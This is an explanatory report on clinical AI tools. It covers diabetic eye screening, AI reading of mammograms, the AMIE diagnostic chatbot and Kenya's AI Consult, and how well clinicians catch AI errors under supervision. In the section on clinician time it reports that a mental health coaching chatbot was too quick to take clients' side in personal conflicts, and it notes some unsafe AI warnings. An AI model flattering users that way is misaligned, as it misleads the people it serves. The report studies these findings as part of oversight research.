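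The software gave a result for 96.1% of the patients whom the centre had graded. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5%. About 24% of the patients had more than mild disease, but the researchers had recruited extra patients with poorly controlled blood sugar. Among the other 500 patients, the share was 19%, and it may be lower in an ordinary clinic. The table applies the trial's accuracy to 1,000 patients, first assuming that 24% have more than mild disease and then assuming that 10% do.

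| Outcome for 1,000 patients | 24% have the disease | 10% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| No result because of poor images | 39 | 39 |
| Ill and flagged | 201 | 84 |
| Ill but missed | 30 | 12 |
| Healthy but flagged | 68 | 80 |
| Healthy and cleared | 662 | 785 |

"Healthy" here includes people with mild retinopathy, who need only a yearly check. Three out of four flagged patients in the first column have the disease, compared with about half in the second. The rest make an unnecessary trip to an eye specialist, who examines them before anyone starts treatment.

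The 30 missed patients matter more, because patients with a negative result are sent home. But the software mostly missed the less urgent cases. It flagged 37 of the 38 patients whose sight was in danger according to the standard photographs, including all 16 with the most advanced form, in which new vessels grow on the retina. When retinal scans also counted toward the diagnosis, it flagged 47 of 51. Doctors also miss cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of the patients who had the disease by the same grading scale.

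### The eye test outside its main trial

The maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. This count doesn't show how many patients each clinic tests.

A German diabetes hospital had much more trouble getting results. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) covers 875 inpatients tested there in 2020 and 2021. Staff could not photograph 10.5% of them properly, and the software rejected the pictures of another 26.1%. Only 63.4% got a result, compared with 96.1% in the American trial.

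Most of that difference probably comes from how the two teams took the pictures. To imitate a busy clinic, the German researchers used no eye drops and did not let staff retake photographs that the software had rejected. In the American trial, only 64.7% of patients completed the photographs at the first attempt, and nearly a quarter needed drops. On a first attempt, the two studies got almost the same result, so a clinic that has no time for retakes is unlikely to reach the advertised 96%.

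Practice also helped. A medical student in the German study had 47% of patients' pictures rejected on the first day and none on the fourth. After a break of more than six months during the pandemic, the rejection rate rose to 19%.

The patients without results were older on average, with smaller pupils and more cataracts. Staff failed to get a full set of pictures from 37% of the patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye. Similarly, in the American trial, 10 of the 33 patients whose images the software rejected had the disease. Rejecting poor images makes the test safer only if the clinic sends those patients to a specialist. If the clinic treats "no result" as a normal result, it will miss some of the people who most need treatment.

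When the software did give a grade, it matched the ophthalmologist's in 54% of patients, was too severe in 41% and too mild in 5%. Agreement would be higher with the American version, which treats both healthy and mildly affected eyes as negative. The European version distinguishes four grades, so calling a healthy eye mildly affected counts as an error. For severe disease, sensitivity was 94% and specificity 91%. The researchers still think a physician should supervise the software, especially because of its false positives.

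Accuracy also depends on the standard of comparison, as with the sepsis alert. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch diabetes programme in which three specialists graded the same images by two sets of criteria. The software's sensitivity was 91% by one set and 68% by the other.

Other companies have since developed similar tests. *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Systemic Complications From Retinal Findings* gives sensitivities of about 96% for EyeArt, which the FDA cleared in 2020, and 92% to 93% for AEYE-DS, which works with a handheld camera. The trials enrolled different patients, so these figures don't show which product is best.

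### What made autonomy acceptable

The eye test answers one question about one disease, so a single trial can measure the whole task. Nobody could do that for all the requests that doctors type into a record reader. But the software was not built to find other eye diseases. In the American trial, it did not flag 6 patients with a possible sign of glaucoma or 13 with changes that can precede macular degeneration, another cause of blindness. A patient who gets a negative result may think her eyes are fine and skip the examination that would have found these problems.

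The small number of possible outputs also limits the harm from errors. The software can't prescribe a drug or recommend surgery, and each output has a fixed response. A positive result is escalated to a specialist, who makes the diagnosis that determines treatment, so a false alarm causes worry and takes up time but does not lead directly to an injection in the eye. A negative result leads to another test a year later. Since retinopathy usually develops over years, many patients whom the software misses once will have another chance to be diagnosed before they lose their sight.

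The software gives no result when it can't assess the images, but a language model drafting a clinical note has no equally dependable way to detect when it should stop.

The maker also takes on legal liability by contract, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes as exceptional. A family doctor can't check a retinal photograph herself, so it would make little sense to hold her responsible for the reading. Although damages can't restore a patient's sight, the contract gives the company a financial reason to keep the test accurate.

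Most importantly, many patients would otherwise have had no eye examination. Suppose 240 of 1,000 patients have the disease, half of all patients see an ophthalmologist, and the ophthalmologist finds 33% to 73% of the cases among them. Between 40 and 88 patients would then get a diagnosis, while the software would flag about 201.

But those patients benefit only if they see the specialist. If half of them never go, about 100 remain untreated, more than three times as many as the software missed, and the test helps about 100 people, only slightly more than the 88 under the best assumption for ordinary care. If 80% go, it helps about 160. A clinic that buys the test should therefore track how many flagged patients see a specialist. Booking the appointment before the patient leaves may do more good than buying a slightly more accurate test.

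### Whether software could clear mammograms alone

The obvious next step in breast screening is to let the software clear low-risk scans without a radiologist. The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested this on 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs (AITIC)*, the researchers also used Transpara and proposed sending only scans that scored above 7 to human readers. The software counted the others as normal.

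Every scan also went through standard double reading, so the researchers could compare both methods on the same women. Leaving low-risk scans to the software cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%, while the number of cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women (Institut national du cancer, 2026). The software's help with the remaining scans evidently made up for any cancers it missed in the scans it cleared.

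The recall rate, however, failed its non-inferiority test. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that it rose by about 15%, from 4.8% to 5.5% of women. That is seven more recalls per 1,000 women for one more cancer detected. A programme might accept that trade-off, but it is worse than in the Swedish trial's early analysis, which found one more cancer for two more recalls.

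*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reviews further evidence in favour of software reading alone, from ScreenTrustCAD, a trial of a different program. AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, which was within the margin for non-inferiority. But this trial and AITIC both measured the software's performance mainly by cancers found at screening, so neither result shows whether AI-only reading would lead to more interval cancers. MASAI's results on interval cancers came only in 2026, and they were for a method that kept a radiologist.

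AI-only reading would meet some of the conditions that made the eye test acceptable. It looks for one disease, the output is a score with a fixed threshold, and a radiologist would still examine every scan the AI flags as suspicious. A programme would need a rule for images too poor to score reliably, and the AI's maker would have to accept responsibility for scans that no radiologist reads.

A missed case would probably do more harm in AI-only breast screening than in the eye test. A woman whose cancer the software overlooks may wait two years for her next mammogram, and a fast-growing tumour can spread in that time. Radiologists also already read every breast scan, so AI-only reading would remove a check that works, whereas the eye test reaches many patients who would otherwise not be screened. The argument for AI-only reading is much stronger in a region that can't find enough radiologists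 to screen women at all.

Current rules are also an obstacle to letting AI clear scans on its own. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that many programmes, including Germany's, require two independent radiologists. The version of Transpara used in both MASAI and the Norwegian comparison of versions is meant to aid a person reading the scan, so clearing scans on its own would be a different use. The EU's AI Act leaves room for autonomous tools, but it doesn't override a screening programme's own rules or extend what a product is authorised to do.

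A programme that obtained permission could keep some protection by having radiologists check some of the cleared scans afterwards. In a region that screens 100,000 women, the Spanish method would save about 127,000 readings. Radiologists could use 10,000 of those readings to check a random sample of cleared scans soon after screening. If they found no cancers, the upper limit on the rate of visible cancers among the cleared scans would be about 3 in 10,000, assuming the radiologists would have noticed them. If they did find some, the programme could recall those women within weeks and lower the threshold before the next round.

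## Diagnostic conversations supervised by physicians

The eye test for people with diabetes gives one of two results, or none. Software that talks with a patient about a new symptom has no fixed set of outputs. Each question it asks depends on the patient's earlier answers, so two patients with the same illness can have very different conversations. Even for a single complaint, such as dizziness, there are too many possible conversations to list.

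Patients also leave out relevant details. A camera records a bleeding vessel whether or not the patient thinks it matters, but a man with chest discomfort may not mention that his father died young of a heart attack unless asked. He may also need an ambulance before the conversation ends.

### A physician watching every chat

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) with real patients. AMIE is a text chatbot that Google built on its Gemini 2.5 language models. Patients used it between April and November 2025 at Healthcare Associates, a primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Google's parent company funded the study, and many of the researchers work for Google.

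The participants were adults who had booked an urgent appointment about a single complaint and whom clinic staff had judged not to need emergency care. The study excluded pregnant patients, anyone with a mental health complaint, and people who had only a phone to chat on. Even so, two patients wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in their chart, one related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. Of the 114 people who started, 100 completed the chat, and 98 of those then saw a doctor.

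AMIE asked about the complaint and the patient's medical history, summarised what it had recorded and invited corrections. It then presented possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with her doctor. Meanwhile, one of seven supervising physicians, all trained in internal medicine, watched the patient's screen over a video call with his camera and microphone off. The physicians had instructions to stop the chat if they feared the patient might harm herself or someone else, if the chat distressed her, if they saw potential for clinical harm, or if she asked to stop. Afterwards, the supervising physician spoke with the patient and corrected any mistakes he had noticed.

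The supervisors never stopped a chat, but they stepped in with a comment three times: once to ask more about a patient's symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

Patients had their appointments up to five days later, though not always with their regular doctor. The doctor received the transcript and an automatic summary, including the possible diagnoses. Doctors returned 60 surveys, and in 16 they reported that they had not had a chance to read this material. They found it helpful in 33 of the other 44, and in 25 of the 44 they thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did.

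### AMIE's diagnoses and plans

Eight weeks after each visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's record and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's first suggestion matched it in 55 of 98 cases (56%). The final diagnosis was among the first three suggestions in 75% of cases and the first seven in 90%.

These figures depend on a rather weak standard for the correct diagnosis. In 52 cases no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so the internists had to rely largely on the doctors' judgement. Many of those doctors had read AMIE's list beforehand, which could have made their diagnoses more likely to match it. In the 46 cases where a test had confirmed the diagnosis, AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower, though still high.

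AMIE also wrote a management plan for each patient, proposing tests, treatment and follow-up, but neither the patient nor the doctor saw it. The researchers put AMIE's plans and the doctors' own into the same format to hide who had written them, and a panel of internists compared them. The panel preferred the doctor's plan in 26 cases and AMIE's in 25, and rated them equal in 47. Its ratings for safety and appropriateness did not differ significantly, but it rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

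The comparison favoured the doctors, who could examine the patient, read her medical record and use AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. It therefore doesn't show how well doctors would have done without AMIE, or how well AMIE would do with the record. With so little information, it was reasonable for AMIE to list many possible illnesses, but checking all of them costs money.

AMIE's confidence in its leading diagnosis tended to rise during a chat whether or not the diagnosis was correct. A clinic therefore could not safely let the software handle high-confidence cases alone and send only the others to a physician.

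### No emergencies and no control group

By the formula given earlier for clean cases, 100 chats without a stop are compatible with a true stop rate of up to 3%. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study, so at that rate as many as 43 patients could have needed a physician to step in. The researchers also switched to a faster version of Gemini after 50 chats because the first had become slow. Counting the two versions separately raises the limit for each to nearly 6%.

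Even these limits apply only to patients like the participants, who were younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients. No participant was sent to emergency care, so the study can't show whether AMIE would recognise a heart attack in time. Participants also knew a physician was watching, which may have discouraged them from challenging the chatbot with things they had read online.

Because every patient used AMIE, the study can't show whether the chat led to better diagnoses, shorter visits or healthier patients. That would take a trial in which some patients went straight to the doctor.

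### Software that checks the clinician

Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, reverses these roles by using a language model to check clinicians' work. Its clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year in practice, talk to the patient, make the diagnosis and choose the treatment. A tool called AI Consult sends their notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which looks for possible errors. A green tick means it found no problem, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. The clinician must acknowledge a red warning before continuing, but can still keep the original decision.

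WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate. She listened to his heart, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

In early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares 20,589 visits to clinicians who had the tool with 18,990 visits to those who did not. Physicians who knew nothing about the tool graded the notes from a sample of visits. The rates below are calculated from the published reductions for March and April, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

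| Type of error | Visits without AI Consult | Visits with AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 28% | 19% |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% |

OpenAI funded the study, selected the graders and took part in the analysis. The graders often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. They also judged visits only from the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes. If clinicians in both groups examined a child's ears but recorded it only when the tool prompted them, the group with the tool would seem to have provided better care. Some of the reduction in errors may therefore reflect better notes rather than better care.

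The graders found a treatment error in 34% of the visits where the tool's last verdict on treatment was a green tick, compared with 68% where it was red. Errors were less common after green, but a clinician who took green to mean "correct" would often have been wrong.

### Getting clinicians to act on the warnings

The first version of Penda's software gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored good advice. The second version ran automatically. At first it checked the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda changed it to run whenever the clinician finished a section of the notes.

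Early tests also produced too many red warnings about incomplete histories, so Penda relaxed the criteria. It added the green tick because clinicians had been waiting to see if a warning would appear.

When the study began, clinicians with the tool left a red warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same share as colleagues for whom the software ran silently, with its warnings hidden. The tool had become slow with many clinicians using it at once, so engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Penda's managers also coached clinicians, told them how they ranked against their peers, and asked them to write their notes during the visit instead of afterwards. After these changes, the share of visits with an unresolved warning fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% in the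 following weeks. The paper attributes much of this improvement to the coaching, though practice and faster software probably helped too.

An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the software produced several red warnings recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because red warnings did not yet appear reliably. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after the software had flagged the case without showing the clinician a warning. The reviewers judged that both deaths might have been preventable if clinicians had seen and followed the warnings.

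### Better notes, but no clear benefit to patients

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether AI Consult helped patients. In a trial at Penda's 16 clinics from April to July 2025, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which WEMU describes as events such as death or unresolved symptoms.

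Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. The two groups were spread unevenly across clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% in the other. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. News reports that treatment failures fell by 23% use this adjusted estimate, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool.

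The notes improved when clinicians had the tool. Expert reviewers who graded 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in those cases, and the headline of the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* is based on this result. But the groups did not differ significantly in correct use of antibiotics or diagnosis of high blood pressure, and clinicians with the tool identified slightly fewer patients as at risk of diabetes (50% versus 54%).

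In the earlier study, graders found treatment errors in about half of all visits, yet in the trial only about 2% of patients had a treatment failure. These results can both be true because most people with a cold recover even if they get an antibiotic they don't need, and untreated high blood pressure rarely does visible harm in two weeks. Patients also may not notice such errors. Korom and colleagues found that patients who had received inappropriate drugs were less likely to look for care elsewhere, perhaps because they had wanted the drugs.

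A larger trial might find a benefit, but Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that such a trial would need about 139,000 patients. Recruiting that many at Penda would take more than three years at the pace of the first trial, and GPT-4o would be long out of date by then.

The trial did not identify a safety problem, but experts who reviewed 1,000 red warnings judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases and partly in 573. The experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow it was justified in only 284 cases. Letting clinicians overrule the software protects patients from bad warnings, but it also allows clinicians to dismiss good ones.

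### How much clinician time supervision takes

Brodeur and colleagues describe several other ways to supervise software that talks to patients. A physician must rate each reply from Mo, a chatbot from the French health insurer Alan, within 15 minutes. If patients see replies immediately, wrong advice could stand uncorrected for that long. *Conversational Medical AI* (2024), an Alan-funded study of Mo, acknowledges 13 physicians who work with the chatbot. In the trial of Therabot, a mental health chatbot, staff monitored every response and contacted the patient if one was inappropriate or raised a safety concern. Hippocratic AI's software hands cases over to nurses but does only low-risk tasks that don't involve diagnosis.

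Google has also run simulated consultations with a version of AMIE that takes the patient's history but gives no medical advice. It sends its proposed diagnoses and plan to a physician, who reviews them before deciding what to tell the patient. The physician doesn't have to be present for the chat, but a patient with an emergency would still need a faster route to help.

Grow Therapy, an American mental health company, relies mainly on escalation. Its chatbot coaches clients between therapy sessions and has instructions not to diagnose or change treatment. According to the company's own account, *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026), a second language model checks each message for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts. If it detects a serious risk, the software pauses the chat, shows a crisis line and notifies the client's therapist. Clinicians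 also review a subset of conversations, including flagged cases of all kinds and a random sample of the rest. These reviewers found that the system was sending people with panic symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, and that the chatbot was too quick to take the client's side in personal conflicts.

The table gives a rough estimate of the clinician time each arrangement needs. The minutes are assumptions, except those for AI Consult, which come from the two Kenyan studies.

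| Arrangement | Clinician time | Hours per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Watching each chat live, as with AMIE | 25 minutes for the chat and 5 for the discussion afterwards | 500 |
| Rating every reply, as with Mo | 10 replies at 45 seconds each | 125 |
| Reading each transcript once | 5 minutes | 83 |
| Escalation and a sample, as at Grow Therapy | 15 minutes for the 1% escalated, 10 minutes for a 5% sample | 11 |
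| AI Consult | 0 to 3.4 extra minutes per visit | 0 to 57, on top of the visits |

Live supervision can't serve many patients. Penda has about 1,000 visits a day, and watching a half-hour chat before each one would take more than 60 physicians working eight-hour shifts. Each patient would still need an appointment afterwards, so the clinic would save time only if the chat shortened the appointment by more than half an hour.

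However, live supervision is affordable for testing software. Lowering the upper limit on the rate of stops from 3% to 0.1% would take about 3,000 chats without a stop, or 1,500 hours of physicians' time, which a large trial could pay for.

Rating every reply takes less time, but physicians have to be available whenever patients are chatting, and they may lose concentration if nearly all the replies are good. Grow Therapy has had 352,649 coaching conversations, and spending five minutes reading each one would have taken more than 29,000 hours.

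AI Consult can cover every visit because a clinician is already there. Visits took 3.4 minutes longer with the tool in the first study, while the typical consultation in the trial lasted 11 minutes with or without it. The model cost about 4 cents per patient. If the software misses an error, the patient usually gets the care she would have had without it, unless a green tick has made the clinician less careful. But a clinic still can't treat patients without a clinician to see them.

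Escalation with sampling could reach those patients, since it needs the least clinician time. It is also the riskiest arrangement for diagnosis, because if the software misses an emergency, the patient may not reach a clinician in time. A developer could start with full review and reduce it in stages, as Utah is doing with prescription renewals. To reduce review for a chatbot like AMIE, the developer would need evidence that includes patients with real emergencies, whom the Boston clinic's staff had screened out before the study began.

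## Experiments on whether clinicians catch AI errors

A physician who reads every reply from a chatbot protects patients only from the mistakes she notices. To measure how many clinicians notice, researchers plant errors in a tool's output, give it to clinicians who don't know which answers are wrong, and count the errors they miss. Most of these experiments measure *errors of commission*, in which a person follows wrong advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes these from *errors of omission*, in which a person misses a problem because the software didn't flag it.

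### Physicians given wrong diagnoses

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate the output critically. They were free to consult diagnostic suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the physicians got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

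The trial's report, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports that physicians averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning with error-free suggestions and 73.3% with flawed ones. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages cover all six cases, although the second group saw errors in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the second group's rate of correct first choices in the cases with errors was about 29 points lower, at roughly 62%.

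The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may be due to correct answers helping one group rather than wrong answers misleading the other. Other research has compared wrong advice with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals who did worse with wrong AI advice than with none. A 2017 meta-analysis cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) covered older decision support software, for tasks such as reading heart traces, and found that wrong advice raised the likelihood of a wrong judgement by 26%.

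Doctors may rely on AI less in ordinary practice than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's material from the notes of those who hadn't, and the two groups' diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans didn't differ significantly. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison covered the notes as a whole, so it doesn't show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

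### Errors in messages and scans

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained factual errors or potentially harmful omissions. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts. In practice, nobody else would check such a reply before the patient read it.

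Researchers had found a similar problem among radiologists before language models were common in hospitals. In an experiment described by Sánchez, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. For each one, they saw a suggested rating they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

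| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These percentages don't apply directly to practice, because no hospital would keep a tool that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. A radiologist who sees an error in every third or fourth scan has much more reason to become suspicious than one who sees an error once a month. On the other hand, the radiologists knew that no patient would suffer from a wrong rating, so they may have been less careful than they would be with real patients.

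Experience gave better protection in a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries, on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. Inexperienced readers rated the scans on which the AI gave a false alarm as normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With so few readers in each group, one unusually sceptical person could change the result considerably.

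### Why a better tool may help less than expected

The number of errors that reach patients depends on both the tool and the reviewer:

errors reaching patients = number of outputs × error rate × share of errors missed

Suppose a hospital's software drafts 10,000 messages a year and 600 of them (6%) contain a harmful error. If reviewers miss two thirds of these, as in the message experiment, 400 reach patients. The hospital then buys a version with half the error rate and expects to halve the harm.

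| | Wrong drafts | Share missed | Errors reaching patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 600 | 67% | 400 |
| New version, equally careful reviewers | 300 | 67% | 200 |
| New version, less careful reviewers | 300 | 90% | 270 |

If the reviewers relax and miss 90% of the new version's errors, the number of errors reaching patients falls by 130 instead of 200. In this example, the new version would help even if nobody read the drafts. But if the reviewers had been careful to begin with and missed only 30% of the old version's errors, 180 would have reached patients. The new version would then do more harm than the old one if they missed more than 60% of its errors.

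The 90% is an assumption, since the experiments described here did not compare more and less accurate versions of the same tool. But there is some reason to expect reviewers to relax as a tool improves and its errors become rarer. Scult and colleagues cite research showing that even highly motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

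A reviewer who no longer practises a task may also lose the skill needed to notice errors in it, which is known as deskilling. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. In this examination, a doctor moves a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

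Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The centres were in a randomised trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from roughly three months before its introduction and three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

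The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The plausible range for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after, so the missed growths may have been mostly less dangerous ones. But advanced adenomas and cancers were too rare in the study to confirm this.

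The comparison between the two periods was not randomized, although the choice of AI days was, so anything else that changed over the winter could have contributed to the drop. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, who have more adenomas. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

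Workload is harder to rule out, because busier doctors may have inspected the bowel more quickly. The study counted 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, 734 of them with AI. It left out the first 100 at each centre after the software arrived, so the real increase was larger. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect detection. She adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients examined without AI were randomly assigned to that group. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

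A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they lost access to it. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

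| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was the improvement among inexperienced doctors while they had AI. However, three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the trial did not count smaller polyps, which may be the ones doctors miss when their attention slips.

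Both results can be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software when researchers tested them without it, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on. If some of that habit carried over to days without AI, doctors would find fewer adenomas then but could recover once they stopped using the software. A third study followed doctors for three years and found no decline in detection without AI, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this reassuring. But doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss.

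There is much stronger evidence that AI raises detection while it is in use. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. But *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice*, a randomised trial, found no significant improvement in adenoma detection. Zhou's own unit at Stanford tried the software for three months, also saw no improvement and stopped using it.

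Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that deskilling makes AI look better in trials than it is. For example, doctors at a hospital might find adenomas in 28% of patients before they have AI. After months of using it, they might find them in 22% without it and 30% with it. A trial run at that point would report a gain of 8 points, but the detection rate with AI would be only 2 points higher than before the hospital had it. Zhou thinks this idea is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

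The Polish study is a reason for a hospital to keep measuring how its doctors do without the software, but not a good enough reason to switch it off. Software sometimes breaks down, and a doctor who has stopped doing her own searching can't make up for what it misses.

### The dispute over reviewing every output

At a meeting of health executives in April 2026, Sri Adusumalli, Penn Medicine's chief health information officer, said that "we humans are terrible at vigilance" over algorithms, according to Becker's Hospital Review. He said that relying on human review as the main protection is unsustainable and that there aren't enough people to do it. Stanford's Michael Pfeffer argued that keeping a human in the loop is neither feasible nor necessary in every case. He thinks a person is critical when someone has to act, for example to give fluids when AI detects that a patient is deteriorating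 from a lack of them.

Scult and colleagues argue that reviewing every output may reduce safety, because a clinician who has to read hundreds of conversations may overlook the few that matter. Most of the team works for Grow Therapy, which would find full review very expensive, but the research on attention they cite is independent of the company.

Professional bodies put more weight on clinicians' judgement. Scult and colleagues acknowledge that the American Psychological Association's 2025 guidance emphasises substantive clinician oversight. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand accept that automation bias can weaken a reader's ability to oversee AI. They also warn of the opposite problem, algorithmic aversion, in which people reject the software's information.

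The experiments support Adusumalli's point that people are poor at catching AI errors, but they don't show that hospitals can safely stop having clinicians check for them. In the example of the drafted messages, reviewers who miss two thirds of errors still stop 200 a year from reaching patients. If each of the 10,000 drafts takes a minute to read, that is 50 minutes of clinician time for each error caught, which seems well worth it for errors that could harm someone. With the better version and the less careful reviewers, only 30 errors are caught, and each takes more than five and a half hours of reading. A hospital might then reasonably use the time for something else, such as a second check by software or a closer look at fewer drafts.

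The two sides also have different tasks in mind. Pfeffer was talking about summaries and citations, many of which a doctor doesn't need to check. Checking matters more for a drafted reply about a new drug or a proposed diagnosis.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to train clinicians to expect errors. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still scored much worse with flawed suggestions. Jan Beger, who works for GE HealthCare, concludes in *The Question Your Validation Can't Answer* that training is necessary but not sufficient. The trial supports the claim that training is not sufficient, but it can't show how much the training helped, because every participant had it.

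Software can also show its sources, as Duke's Scout does. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 dermatology physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. The physicians each answered 16 questions. For each question, they answered alone, then saw an AI answer with citations, rated whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer. The AI's errors were its own, not planted. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

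Physicians were more willing to follow the AI's advice, good or bad, when they thought a citation supported it. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in 93 of 121 cases if they thought a citation supported it, and in 17 of 50 if they did not. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought a citation supported the AI, and in 23 of 25 if they did not. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supporting citations at random. Physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Even so, the experiment shows that a link to a source doesn't guarantee that readers will catch a wrong answer.

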